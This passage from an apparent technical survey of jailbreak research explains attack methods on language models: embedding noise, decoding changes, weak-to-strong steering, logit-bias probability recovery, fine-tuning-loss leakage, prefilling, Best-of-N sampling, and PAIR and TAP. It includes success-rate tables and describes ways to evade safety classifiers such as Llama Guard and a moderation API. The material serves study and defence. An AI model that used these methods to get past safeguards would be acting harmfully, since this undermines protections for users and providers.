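| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |

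The perplexity filter scored the whole prompt against a threshold of 1,000. It hardly affected even the random strings, whose perplexity was far below that of GCG's suffixes. A suffix only needs lower perplexity than GCG's usual output to pass this filter.

### What fluency buys an attacker

Fluent attack text gets past filters that check only for improbable text, often with little loss in success rate. Fluency doesn't hide the user's request or the model's reply. Llama Guard 3, which classifies the content of the reply, had a block rate between 52% and 56% for all three kinds of suffix. Logit-gap steering still succeeded more often than the other methods with this filter in place, but Li and Liu attribute that lead to the variety of their eight suffixes, which tend to fail on different requests.

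A classifier that reads the prompt can also recognise a harmful request in fluent language. A small version of Llama Guard blocked every successful GCD attack on Llama-3-8B when the search didn't take the classifier into account. When Turbal and colleagues added the classifier's score to the loss, 87.5% of the attacks got past it and still obtained a harmful answer. An attacker needs the classifier's scores, or those of a close substitute, to optimise against it directly.

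Readable attack text also doesn't necessarily transfer to closed models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Li and Liu's suffixes succeeded on 5.4% of requests, compared with 4.0% for adding "Sure, here's". That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

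## Attacks on embeddings and decoding in open-weight models

An attacker who uses a suffix, readable or not, usually still gives the model text and lets the software pick the reply's tokens by its usual rule. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can instead give it vectors that correspond to no text, or use a sampling rule that the developer never intended. These attacks on embeddings and decoding leave the model's weights unchanged. The same person could also fine-tune the weights, which can remove safety behaviour entirely, as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes.

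### Optimising vectors instead of tokens

GCG is slow because tokens can't change in small steps. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, avoid the problem by appending free vectors to the embeddings of the request. They adjust these vectors to lower the token-forcing loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}(e_t)\right)$$

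Here $e_t$ holds the added vectors after step $t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. For example, with a step size of 0.01, a vector (0.40, −0.10) with gradient (3.0, −0.02) becomes (0.39, −0.09). Both entries change by 0.01, although the first gradient entry is 150 times larger in magnitude. Schwinn and colleagues tried four other update rules and found this one the most stable.

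Each step of an embedding attack adjusts thousands of numbers at once after one forward and one backward pass, whereas GCG tests 512 candidates to change one token. Unlike PGD, an embedding attack doesn't have to turn its result into real tokens. However, it works only for someone who runs the model, because an API accepts only text and no text produces the optimised vectors.

The attack needed an average of nine steps to produce the affirmative opening on four open 7-billion-parameter models, including Llama-2 and Vicuna. Schwinn and colleagues report that this was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token searches. On Llama-2, 68.5% of attacks succeeded at the first step that produced the opening. The rate rose to 100% when the researchers checked replies throughout the optimisation and counted an attack as successful if any reply succeeded.

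These rates come from phrase matching, so they probably include some empty answers. A toxicity classifier gave significantly higher scores to the replies produced under attack on three of the four models, which suggests that the attack did more than remove apologies.

One set of vectors can also work for many requests, which makes the attack universal. After 90 steps on 130 requests, a universal attack succeeded on 93.6% of the remaining requests to Llama-2. Fine-tuning the model for 50 steps succeeded on 88.8% and used more memory.

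### Random noise instead of optimisation

The attacker may not need to optimise the vectors. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) add random Gaussian noise to the embedding of every token in the prompt, let the model answer, then repeat with new noise. They tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 100 requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply. I-GCG is the version by Jia and colleagues.

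| Model | No attack | I-GCG | Optimised vectors | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies, and the researchers read every reply it marked as harmful. The first success typically came within a minute on one graphics processor, compared with about twelve minutes for I-GCG. Too little noise leaves the refusals in place, and too much produces gibberish or endless repetition, so Dubey and colleagues tuned the amount for each model on a small sample of harmful requests.

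The last column is not quite comparable with the others, which allow 20 replies per request. On Qwen, the noise attack succeeded on only 93% of requests within 20 tries and needed up to 160 for the rest. Optimised vectors did slightly better within 20 tries. The last two models answered nearly every request without an attack, so their results are little use for judging any of the methods.

The noise attack also benefits from variety, because its 20 tries use 20 different inputs. Each of the other attacks reused one fixed change and usually got the same kind of reply all 20 times. Dubey and colleagues did not compare embedding noise with sampling at a higher temperature, which would also have added variety. Even so, the noise attack needed an average of only 1.8 tries on Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely answered the plain requests.

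### Testing unlearning and training against attacks

Researchers also use embedding attacks to test unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. Under the best attack, the unlearned model gave the right answer at least once for 30.9% of the questions. Without an attack, it did so for 27.8% when sampled 100 times per question at a high temperature.

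Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since the attacked model had many attempts at each question and the original model had only one. Guessing is less likely to explain the results on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, where the attack raised the word overlap with the correct answers from under 0.3 to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Developers can use the same attacks to make models harder to jailbreak. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of a model and trains it to refuse anyway. An earlier method, R2D2, used GCG attacks, which needed 2,565 forward passes each. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced GCG with ten steps of an embedding attack and kept each change small compared with a typical embedding. The whole training took at least 299 times less computation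 than R2D2.

The resulting robustness carried over to text attacks. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% against one trained with the new method. Phi-3-mini, trained with a variant of the method, resisted every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack on 40 requests. However, the test was small, and SecAlign had also looked robust when tested with standard GCG.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but accepted the same request when it was phrased as a polite question. Its training data paired refusals with commands, so it had partly learned to refuse sentences phrased as commands. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a later method, MixAT, adds some token-level attacks to the training with a similar running time.

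### Changing how the reply is chosen

An attacker who leaves the input alone can still change how the software picks each token. The commonest setting is the temperature $T$, which reshapes the probabilities before sampling:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the toy model opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.98 and "Sure" with probability 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "Sure" rises to about 0.125. The chance that at least one of ten samples opens with "Sure" then rises from 18% to 74%.

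Two other settings limit which tokens can appear. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches $p$, and top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable. With $p = 0.9$, "Sorry" alone reaches the limit, so "Sure" cannot appear, while $k = 2$ keeps both words available.

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2023) showed that varying decoding settings could be enough to make open models answer harmful requests. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2024) compared this approach with GCG on AdvBench and used a separate model to score how harmful the replies were.

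| Attack on Llama-2 | ASR, 13B | Harm score, 13B | ASR, 70B | Harm score, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.12 | 0.2% | 0.77 |
| GCG | 25.4% | 2.45 | 56.2% | 3.06 |
| Best temperature | 94.0% | 2.54 | 80.3% | 1.84 |
| Best top-k | 95.9% | 2.60 | 61.9% | 1.16 |
| Best top-p | 94.8% | 2.64 | 61.3% | 1.19 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that changing the decoding settings takes on the order of ten forward passes, whereas prompt search takes about a thousand forward and a hundred backward passes. But on the 70-billion-parameter model, although the best top-k setting had a higher attack success rate than GCG, its replies scored barely higher for harm than the unattacked model's, so many of its "successes" were probably harmless text without a refusal phrase. Zhao and colleagues also report that Huang's attack never worked when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions,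 stayed in place.

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for newer models. Their program, BOA, searches the tree of possible replies to an unchanged request. It first samples ten replies. If none is harmful, it explores less likely branches, guided by a judge that scores unfinished replies. For the first 20 tokens, it gives every allowed token an equal chance, because the most probable openings are usually refusals.

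With each model's default settings and ten minutes per request, BOA found a harmful reply for 34.4% of 128 requests on Gemma 3 4B, 24.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 21.1% on Qwen 3 8B. Ordinary sampling found one for 32.0%, 11.7% and 14.1% respectively while processing the same number of tokens. When Lin and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 8B to top-k sampling, BOA's rate passed 90%, even with $k = 5$.

These figures show that harmful replies exist, but they don't measure how often a user would see one. BOA accepts a reply if it is at least a ten-thousandth as probable as a typical reply of the same length. Lin and colleagues equate this with a jailbreak that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but an accepted reply can be far rarer than that. If a typical long reply has a probability of $10^{-20}$, BOA accepts one with a probability of $10^{-24}$. Many such replies could together be common, but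 only sampling would show whether they are. The judge may also have wrongly labeled some of the replies BOA found as harmful.

Sampling settings still affect measured safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the success rate of one prompt-based attack, LAA, rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on reasoning models with extra safety training succeeded more often as sampling became more random. Temperature had the largest effect, especially above 0.8.

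### Steering a large model with two small ones

Higher temperatures raise the probability of every unlikely token, including nonsense. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, raises only the tokens that an unsafe model would prefer. It needs two small models, one with safety training and one that answers harmful requests, and combines their probabilities with those of the large target:

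$$\tilde{p}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{large}}(y) \left(\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y)}{p_{\text{safe}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $y$ is a possible next token, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and $Z$ makes the results sum to one. In a toy vocabulary of three words, with a request to name a colour and $\alpha = 1$, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Large | Small, unsafe | Small, safe | Ratio | Large × ratio | Result |
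|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0625 | 0.056 | 0.10 |
| Sure | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.400 | 0.75 |
| blue | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.15 |

The large model now opens with "Sorry" 10% of the time instead of 90%. Once the reply begins with "Sure", the two small models tend to assign similar probabilities to the next words, so the ratio of those probabilities moves towards 1 and the large model writes most of the answer itself. All three models must share a vocabulary.

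With $\alpha = 1.5$ and 7-billion-parameter small models, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of AdvBench requests to both sizes of Llama-2. Its harm scores of 3.85 and 3.90 were well above those for changed sampling settings, and above the small unsafe model's 3.36. The two small models added about 20% to the computation for the 70-billion-parameter target. However, the attacker first has to fine-tune a small model to be unsafe. When Zhao and colleagues instead used a base model without safety training, the success rate fell to 36–40%.

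Emulated disalignment, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, needs no fine-tuning. It contrasts one model before and after safety training:

$$p_{\text{ED}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y) \left(\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)}{p_{\text{chat}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Safety training makes some replies more probable than in the base model and others less probable. The ratio applies the reverse of that shift to the base model. Suppose the base model gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "blue" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the chat model has the probabilities of the large model in the table. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "Sorry" falls from the base model's 0.2 to 0.006.

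Zhou and colleagues told base models to act maliciously and measured how often classifiers flagged the replies as harmful. Emulated disalignment raised the average rate from 21.3% to 37.0% for Llama-2 and from 27.4% to 57.6% for Alpaca. They conclude that stronger safety training can increase the potential for harm, although in their controlled tests the attack weakened again for the safest models.

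The attacker already has a base model without safety training, so the attack should be judged by whether it makes the model's answers more useful. The results leave that doubtful. On one set of harmless queries, the share of Llama-2 replies that Llama Guard flagged rose from 5.3% to 23.5%, which suggests the method partly just makes the text nastier.

### Where refusal acts

Zhao and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of safe and unsafe Llama-2 models on 500 examples. The probabilities differed most at the start of the reply and less as it went on, and the models shared more than half of their ten most probable tokens. This supports the view that safety training in such models mainly changes the first few tokens and leaves the ability to answer intact. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that prefilling still works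 on recent open-weight models, which this view would also explain.

Where a model stores refusal is a separate question from when refusal acts. In Dubey and colleagues' comparison, removing selected neurons produced harmful replies to 91% of requests on average, compared with 94% for removing a refusal direction. Adding noise to the input, which changes neither, worked at least as well. Since such different interventions all stop refusals, the success of any one of them is weak evidence that refusal is stored in the part it changes.

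Safety training also doesn't have to be this shallow. Lin and colleagues tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings. BOA found no harmful replies with default settings and found them for only 2.3% of requests with top-k sampling. But Lin and colleagues didn't attack that model's embeddings.

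### Models served only through an API

A company that serves a model through an API controls the tokenizer, the sampling software and any filters around the model. Users can't submit vectors or noise, and steering needs far more of the output probabilities than a text reply reveals. The decoding results partly apply to APIs that let users set the temperature, but the provider can limit the range. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that someone who runs an open model can also trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. A 100% success rate on a bare open model therefore can't be used to estimate the risk from a closed one.

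Zhao and colleagues argue that their method could work on closed models that reveal some token scores, but they did not test this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a more indirect risk, in which attackers could study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An attack based on such a weakness would still have to work as text.

The evidence about the largest open-weight models is limited too. Dubey and colleagues tested no models above 9 billion parameters, and the steering experiments used models from 2023. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tests of tampering with the model.

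## Attacks through a model's API

A provider that serves a model through an API (application programming interface) keeps the weights private, so outside attackers can't compute gradients. But some APIs report token probabilities, let users write the start of the reply, or let them fine-tune a copy of the model and see the training loss. An attacker can use each of these features in place of a gradient search, or to guide a simpler search.

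### Random search on output probabilities

GCG uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. It then evaluates those swaps exactly, which requires only the probability of the target string. An attacker who can read that probability can therefore test random changes instead.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) put the request into a handwritten template of rules and add a 25-token suffix. Each step of the search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix and keeps the change if it raises the log-probability of "Sure" as the first token of the reply. The search runs for up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts. For hard requests, it can start from a suffix that worked on an easier one, which they call self-transfer. Boreiko and colleagues tested this attack as PRS.

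The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests. A reply counted as a success only if the judge, GPT-4, gave it the top score of 10.

| Target model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o (custom template) | 72% | – | 100% |

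Zou and colleagues considered it risky to force only the first token. In this attack, the template already specifies what should follow that token, so the search only has to get the model to produce the first token.

The attack's success therefore depends heavily on whoever writes the template. On GPT-4o, the standard template had a success rate of 0% and random search hardly improved it, while a rewritten template reached 72% with no search. On R2D2, the model trained against GCG, the standard template reached 12% with search and self-transfer, while a template containing an example of a harmful answer reached 90% without either.

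OpenAI's API returned only the 20 most probable tokens, but a prompt could usually get "Sure" onto that list. Noise was a bigger problem, because the log-probability of the first token varied even when Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. A search can therefore keep a change to the prompt that had no real effect.

### Using a local model to choose the queries

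*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) keeps GCG's two stages but replaces the gradient with scores from a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. In each round, the program makes 8,192 random one-token changes to the best suffix so far, scores the results on the local model, and sends only the 32 best-scoring ones to the target. It also keeps the 128 best suffixes, so it can return to an earlier one if the current one stops improving.

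One attack tried to make the target print an exact harmful string, which is harder than an ordinary jailbreak. It succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model that continues text instead of chatting, at a cost of at most 10 cents per string. Much of this success came from the starting prompt, which repeated the target string as many times as would fit. For 28% of the strings, the model continued the repetition before the attack had begun searching for a better prompt. When the search started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings.

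A test on open models shows more clearly what the queries add. Suffixes optimised on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna never made the 7-billion-parameter version produce the exact string. When the program used the larger model only to rank candidate suffixes and queried the smaller one, the success rate was 38.8%.

The local model helps, but the attack can work without it. Hayase and colleagues also tested a version that tries one random swap at each position, finds the position where the loss falls most, and tests further swaps only there. On Vicuna-7B, this version outperformed ordinary GCG by about 30% in the number of queries, even though GCG had access to gradients.

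The same search works on a safety classifier that reports scores. OpenAI's moderation service returned a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and the search minimised the sum. After 2,000 requests, it had found a 20-token suffix that kept 99.2% of 554 new harmful texts from being flagged. About a third of the full set went unflagged without a suffix.

### Recovering probabilities that the API hides

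To score an exact string, Hayase and colleagues needed the probabilities of tokens far below the five that OpenAI's API then reported. The API also let users add a bias $b$ to any token's score, which could lift that token into the top five. The true probability then follows from the reported one:

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{biased}}}{e^{b}(1 - p_{\text{biased}}) + p_{\text{biased}}}$$

If a bias of 6.9 (so that $e^b$ is about 1,000) raises "Sure" to a reported probability of 0.5, its true probability is about 0.001.

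In March 2024, OpenAI changed the API so that the bias no longer affected which tokens it reported. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote that this made such attacks ineffective, but Hayase and colleagues noted that, as of May 2024, an attacker could still find a token's probability by binary search. The attacker raises and lowers the token's bias to find the point where it becomes the model's first choice. The bias at that point equals the gap between the token's score and the score of the original first choice. Finding each value this way takes many queries instead of one.

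### Random search without a template

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, a program that uses neither a template nor a carefully chosen start. It begins with random tokens, tests 1,024 random changes at each step and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

RAILS uses a stricter loss than GCG, whose loss doesn't depend on the order of the tokens' probabilities. RAILS sets a token's loss to 100 if the model's most probable reply differs from the target at an earlier token. If the tokens of the toy target "Sure", "it's", "blue" have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8, the three losses are 3.91, 100 and 100. If the probabilities are reversed, the losses keep their ordinary values of 0.22, 0.69 and 3.91, provided "it's" is the most probable second word. RAILS mixes this loss with a small share of the ordinary one.

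When the search ends, RAILS picks 100 suffixes from its history, half for their low loss and half from other points in the search. It collects the model's answer to each one and submits up to 20 that a classifier accepts. The success rate was 90.2% on Llama-2-7B, 92.7% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on three other open models.

RAILS's high success rates depend heavily on selecting suffixes from its search history. In an experiment on Llama-2-7B with 250,000 evaluations per method, RAILS reached 42% and GCG 45% with one suffix per request and no selection, a difference within the margin of error. Selection raised RAILS to 78%, even when only one final suffix counted, and a version without the new loss still reached 77%. However, the selection step had already checked up to 100 replies, an advantage GCG did not have. The results therefore support the claim that random search can match GCG, but not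 that it is twice as good.

RAILS needs the probability of every token in the target string, and on Llama-2-7B it took an average of 173 steps, or about 177,000 evaluations, to first succeed. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open models at once and transferred them to closed models, rather than running RAILS on the closed models directly. Optimising on several models is easier without gradients because each model can use its own tokenizer. The transferred suffixes succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo.

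No single set of source models achieved all three rates. The set that produced the first two reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 41 requests, which would make the gap between 12.2% and 22.0% only four requests. The closed models targeted were old by 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about newer systems.

### Reading the score from a fine-tuning service

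An API that hides probabilities can still reveal them if it offers fine-tuning. The customer uploads example prompts with the desired replies, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and may report the training loss. This loss is usually the average negative log-probability of the reply's tokens, which is the token-forcing loss divided by the number of tokens in the reply.

An attacker can therefore upload a training example with the request and a candidate suffix as the prompt and the target string as the reply. For the three-token toy target, a reported average loss of 1.61 per token means a total of 4.83. The learning rate must be so low that training hardly changes the model, because otherwise later scores would come from an altered copy. The attacker must also match each score to its candidate, which is harder if the service shuffles the examples, averages their losses or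 rounds the result. The attacker can then use the finished suffix on the ordinary model, without a fine-tuned copy.

A provider can make this attack harder by setting a minimum learning rate or reporting only coarse averages of the loss. Removing the loss entirely would make the service less useful, because honest customers use it to see whether their training is working.

### Writing the start of the reply

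Prefilling lets the user write the first words of the model's reply, which the chat template normally prevents. Developers can use it to make a reply begin in a particular format, but an attacker can use it to supply the affirmative opening that a suffix search would otherwise have to force the model to produce.

Writing the start of a model's answer can prevent a refusal because safety training in many models mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. If the toy model opens with "Sorry" 98% of the time, writing "Sure" for it skips the step at which it would probably have refused. The model can still refuse later, but it has to break off an answer it appears to have begun.

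Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Claude models through Anthropic's API, which did not report log-probabilities for those models but did allow prefilling. They combined their handwritten template with either prefilling or suffixes optimised on GPT-4, and compared the two attacks.

| Target model | Transferred suffix | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% |
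| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

Prefilling needed no search and worked where transfer had failed completely. But these success rates also depend on the template and on repeated attempts. The attack on Claude 2.1 used up to 100 restarts, and the judge wrongly counted some of the model's replies as successful jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues found that prefilling can also produce incomplete or off-topic answers.

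With an open-weight model, the user can always write the start of the reply, so the developer can't switch prefilling off.

### Asking thousands of times

Even an API that returns only text lets a user send the same request many times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) send many copies of one request, randomly scrambling, capitalising or replacing some letters in each but keeping the text readable. The attack stops when a copy gets a harmful reply. The researchers tested 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every reply that the automated judge had flagged as harmful, because a judge's false positives accumulate over many samples.

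Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 samples and 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the rates at the same sample counts were 50% and 89%. The attack also reached 52% within 10,000 samples on a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. The method extends to other kinds of input. With 7,200 samples, it succeeded on 56% of requests given to GPT-4o as images of text.

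With 500 samples per request, copies with altered letters succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as unaltered copies, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the final text success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, so a provider can't stop the attack just by fixing the temperature at 0.

But a copy often succeeds by chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at temperature 1, the prompts worked between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model.

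### Why success rises slowly

If every try succeeds independently with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Real success rates rise much more slowly with repeated tries than a fixed chance of success per try would predict. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% of requests succeeded within 100 tries. If all the requests had been equally difficult, that would imply a 0.53% chance per try, and the success rate would have passed 99% by 1,000 tries and 99.99% by 10,000. The measured rate at 10,000 was 78%.

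The main reason is that some requests are much harder than others. Difficulty also seems to depend partly on the request, because attacks succeeded on the requests in a similar order across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the rise with a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that $b$ is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in samples multiplies the left side by about 0.53. This gives 62% at 1,000 samples and 88% at 100,000. The researchers also fitted the law to the first 1,000 samples and predicted the success rate at 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

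Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent isn't constant. In this model, each request $i$ has a barrier $E_i$, one try succeeds with probability of about $e^{-E_i}$, and the barriers follow a bell curve:

$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \mathbb{E}_i\left[\exp\left(-N e^{-E_i}\right)\right]$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. A typical request therefore takes about 81 tries per success, and one two standard deviations harder takes about 2,750. Under this statistical model, the failure rate eventually falls faster than any power law, which might explain why the earlier forecasts were too low.

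Biroli used the model to extrapolate from at most 100 samples to 10,000. The model offers a more plausible explanation than a curve fit alone, but the evidence comes from open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of that evidence also comes from adding noise to the embeddings instead of altering letters. Neither formula guarantees that every request will eventually succeed on a current closed model.

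An attacker can also raise the chance of success per try. Hughes and colleagues began each prompt with a long series of examples in which harmful requests were answered. This alone worked on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but combined with repeated sampling, it cut the number of samples needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

Repeated sampling remains effective on some newer models. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) uses the name Best-of-N for a different method, in which an attacker model writes each new prompt. Increasing the number of prompts from one to 120 raised the average success rate from 3.3% to 42.8% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 9.3% to 47.2% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

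### What removing a feature stops

The API details in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, when they were changing quickly. OpenAI removed log-probabilities for prompt tokens around September 2023, began reporting them for reply tokens in December, and closed the bias shortcut in March 2024. A success rate that depends on one of these features therefore applies only to the API as it was when tested.

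Hiding probabilities stops the simplest search on the target model, but an attacker can still optimise a suffix on another model and transfer it, as the results on Claude 3 Sonnet show. If prefilling is disabled, the attacker can't write the start of the model's response and has to elicit it through the prompt. That can be a real obstacle, since prefilling always worked on Claude 3 Opus and the transferred suffixes never did.

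A provider can't prevent repeated sampling without refusing to answer people who ask again, but it can limit the number of requests per account or look for thousands of near-copies of one message. Looking for near-copies would be less effective against an attacker model that words every attempt differently.

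## Attacker models that refine prompts and tree search

An attacker who sees only replies can't measure whether a new prompt made a refusal slightly less likely. But a refusal often includes a reason or an offer that can guide the next prompt. If the toy model replies that it can't name colours but can describe a painting, a person might next ask which paint a character in a story buys. An attacker model automates this kind of guess. It reads the refusal and a judge's score, then writes a new prompt in ordinary language. It replaces the gradient as the source of candidate prompts, but its next attempt may not be better than the last.

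### How PAIR works

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced the best-known version, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It uses an attacker model, a target model and a judge, and repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a short note on how to improve the last attempt, followed by a new prompt.
2. The target model answers the new prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
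3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the jailbreak succeeded.
4. If it did not, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker model's conversation and goes back to step 1.

The attacker model's context begins with instructions that state the request, the words the target's reply should begin with, and one of three strategies: role-play, logical argument or appeal to authority. The instructions also include a few example prompts and explain why they might work. The program then adds each attempt to the context and, in long runs, keeps only the most recent ones.

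One such conversation is called a stream, and PAIR runs many of them in parallel. With a fixed number of queries, an attacker can run a few long streams, which refine each idea many times, or many short ones, which make more fresh starts. Chao and colleagues found that most successes came at the first or second query of a stream. Beyond 50 steps, results got worse because the attacker model began to repeat itself. They chose 30 streams of three steps each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. The program stops when the judge accepts a reply or the streams run out of steps. Since the first prompt in each stream uses no feedback, much of PAIR's success probably comes from its many fresh starts rather than refinement.

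The table gives results on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge.

| Target model | ASR | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

PAIR's average number of queries per successful jailbreak exceeded the twenty in the paper's title on four of the six models it jailbroke. This average excludes the requests on which PAIR failed. If each failure used all 90 queries, the attack on GPT-4 took about 58 queries per request, or 121 per successful jailbreak. Both figures are far below GCG's 256,000. On Vicuna, PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three cents on average, while GCG took 1.8 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

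### Adding branches and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, identified two sources of waste in PAIR. Its streams all start from the same context, so many of their first prompts are nearly identical. The attacker model also often changes the subject, and most of its prompts no longer ask for what the original request did. Their method, tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), keeps a set of promising prompts and treats each round as a new level of a tree:

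1. For every prompt in the set, the attacker model writes $b$ new versions, using that prompt's own history.
2. An evaluator, another language model, discards versions that ask for something other than the original request.
3. The program sends the remaining versions to the target model, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. Otherwise, the program keeps the $w$ highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

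*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, the same kind of search that BEAST runs over tokens. If $C_{t+1}$ is the set of new versions and $r$ is the score, the next set of prompts is

$$S_{t+1} = \operatorname{Top}_w\left(\{p \in C_{t+1} : p \text{ is on topic}\};\; r\right)$$

Suppose TAP is attacking the toy model with "Name a colour" as the request, $b = 4$ and $w = 3$. Three prompts remain from the last round, so the attacker model writes twelve new versions. The evaluator removes seven of them because they ask for something else, such as the name of a fruit. The program sends the other five to the target, gets scores of 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and keeps the three highest-scoring prompts. If the next round goes the same way, the two rounds take ten queries to the target.

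| Pruning | Queries, this round | Queries, next round |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic prompts and width | 5 | 5 |
| Width only | 12 | 12 |
| None | 12 | 48 |

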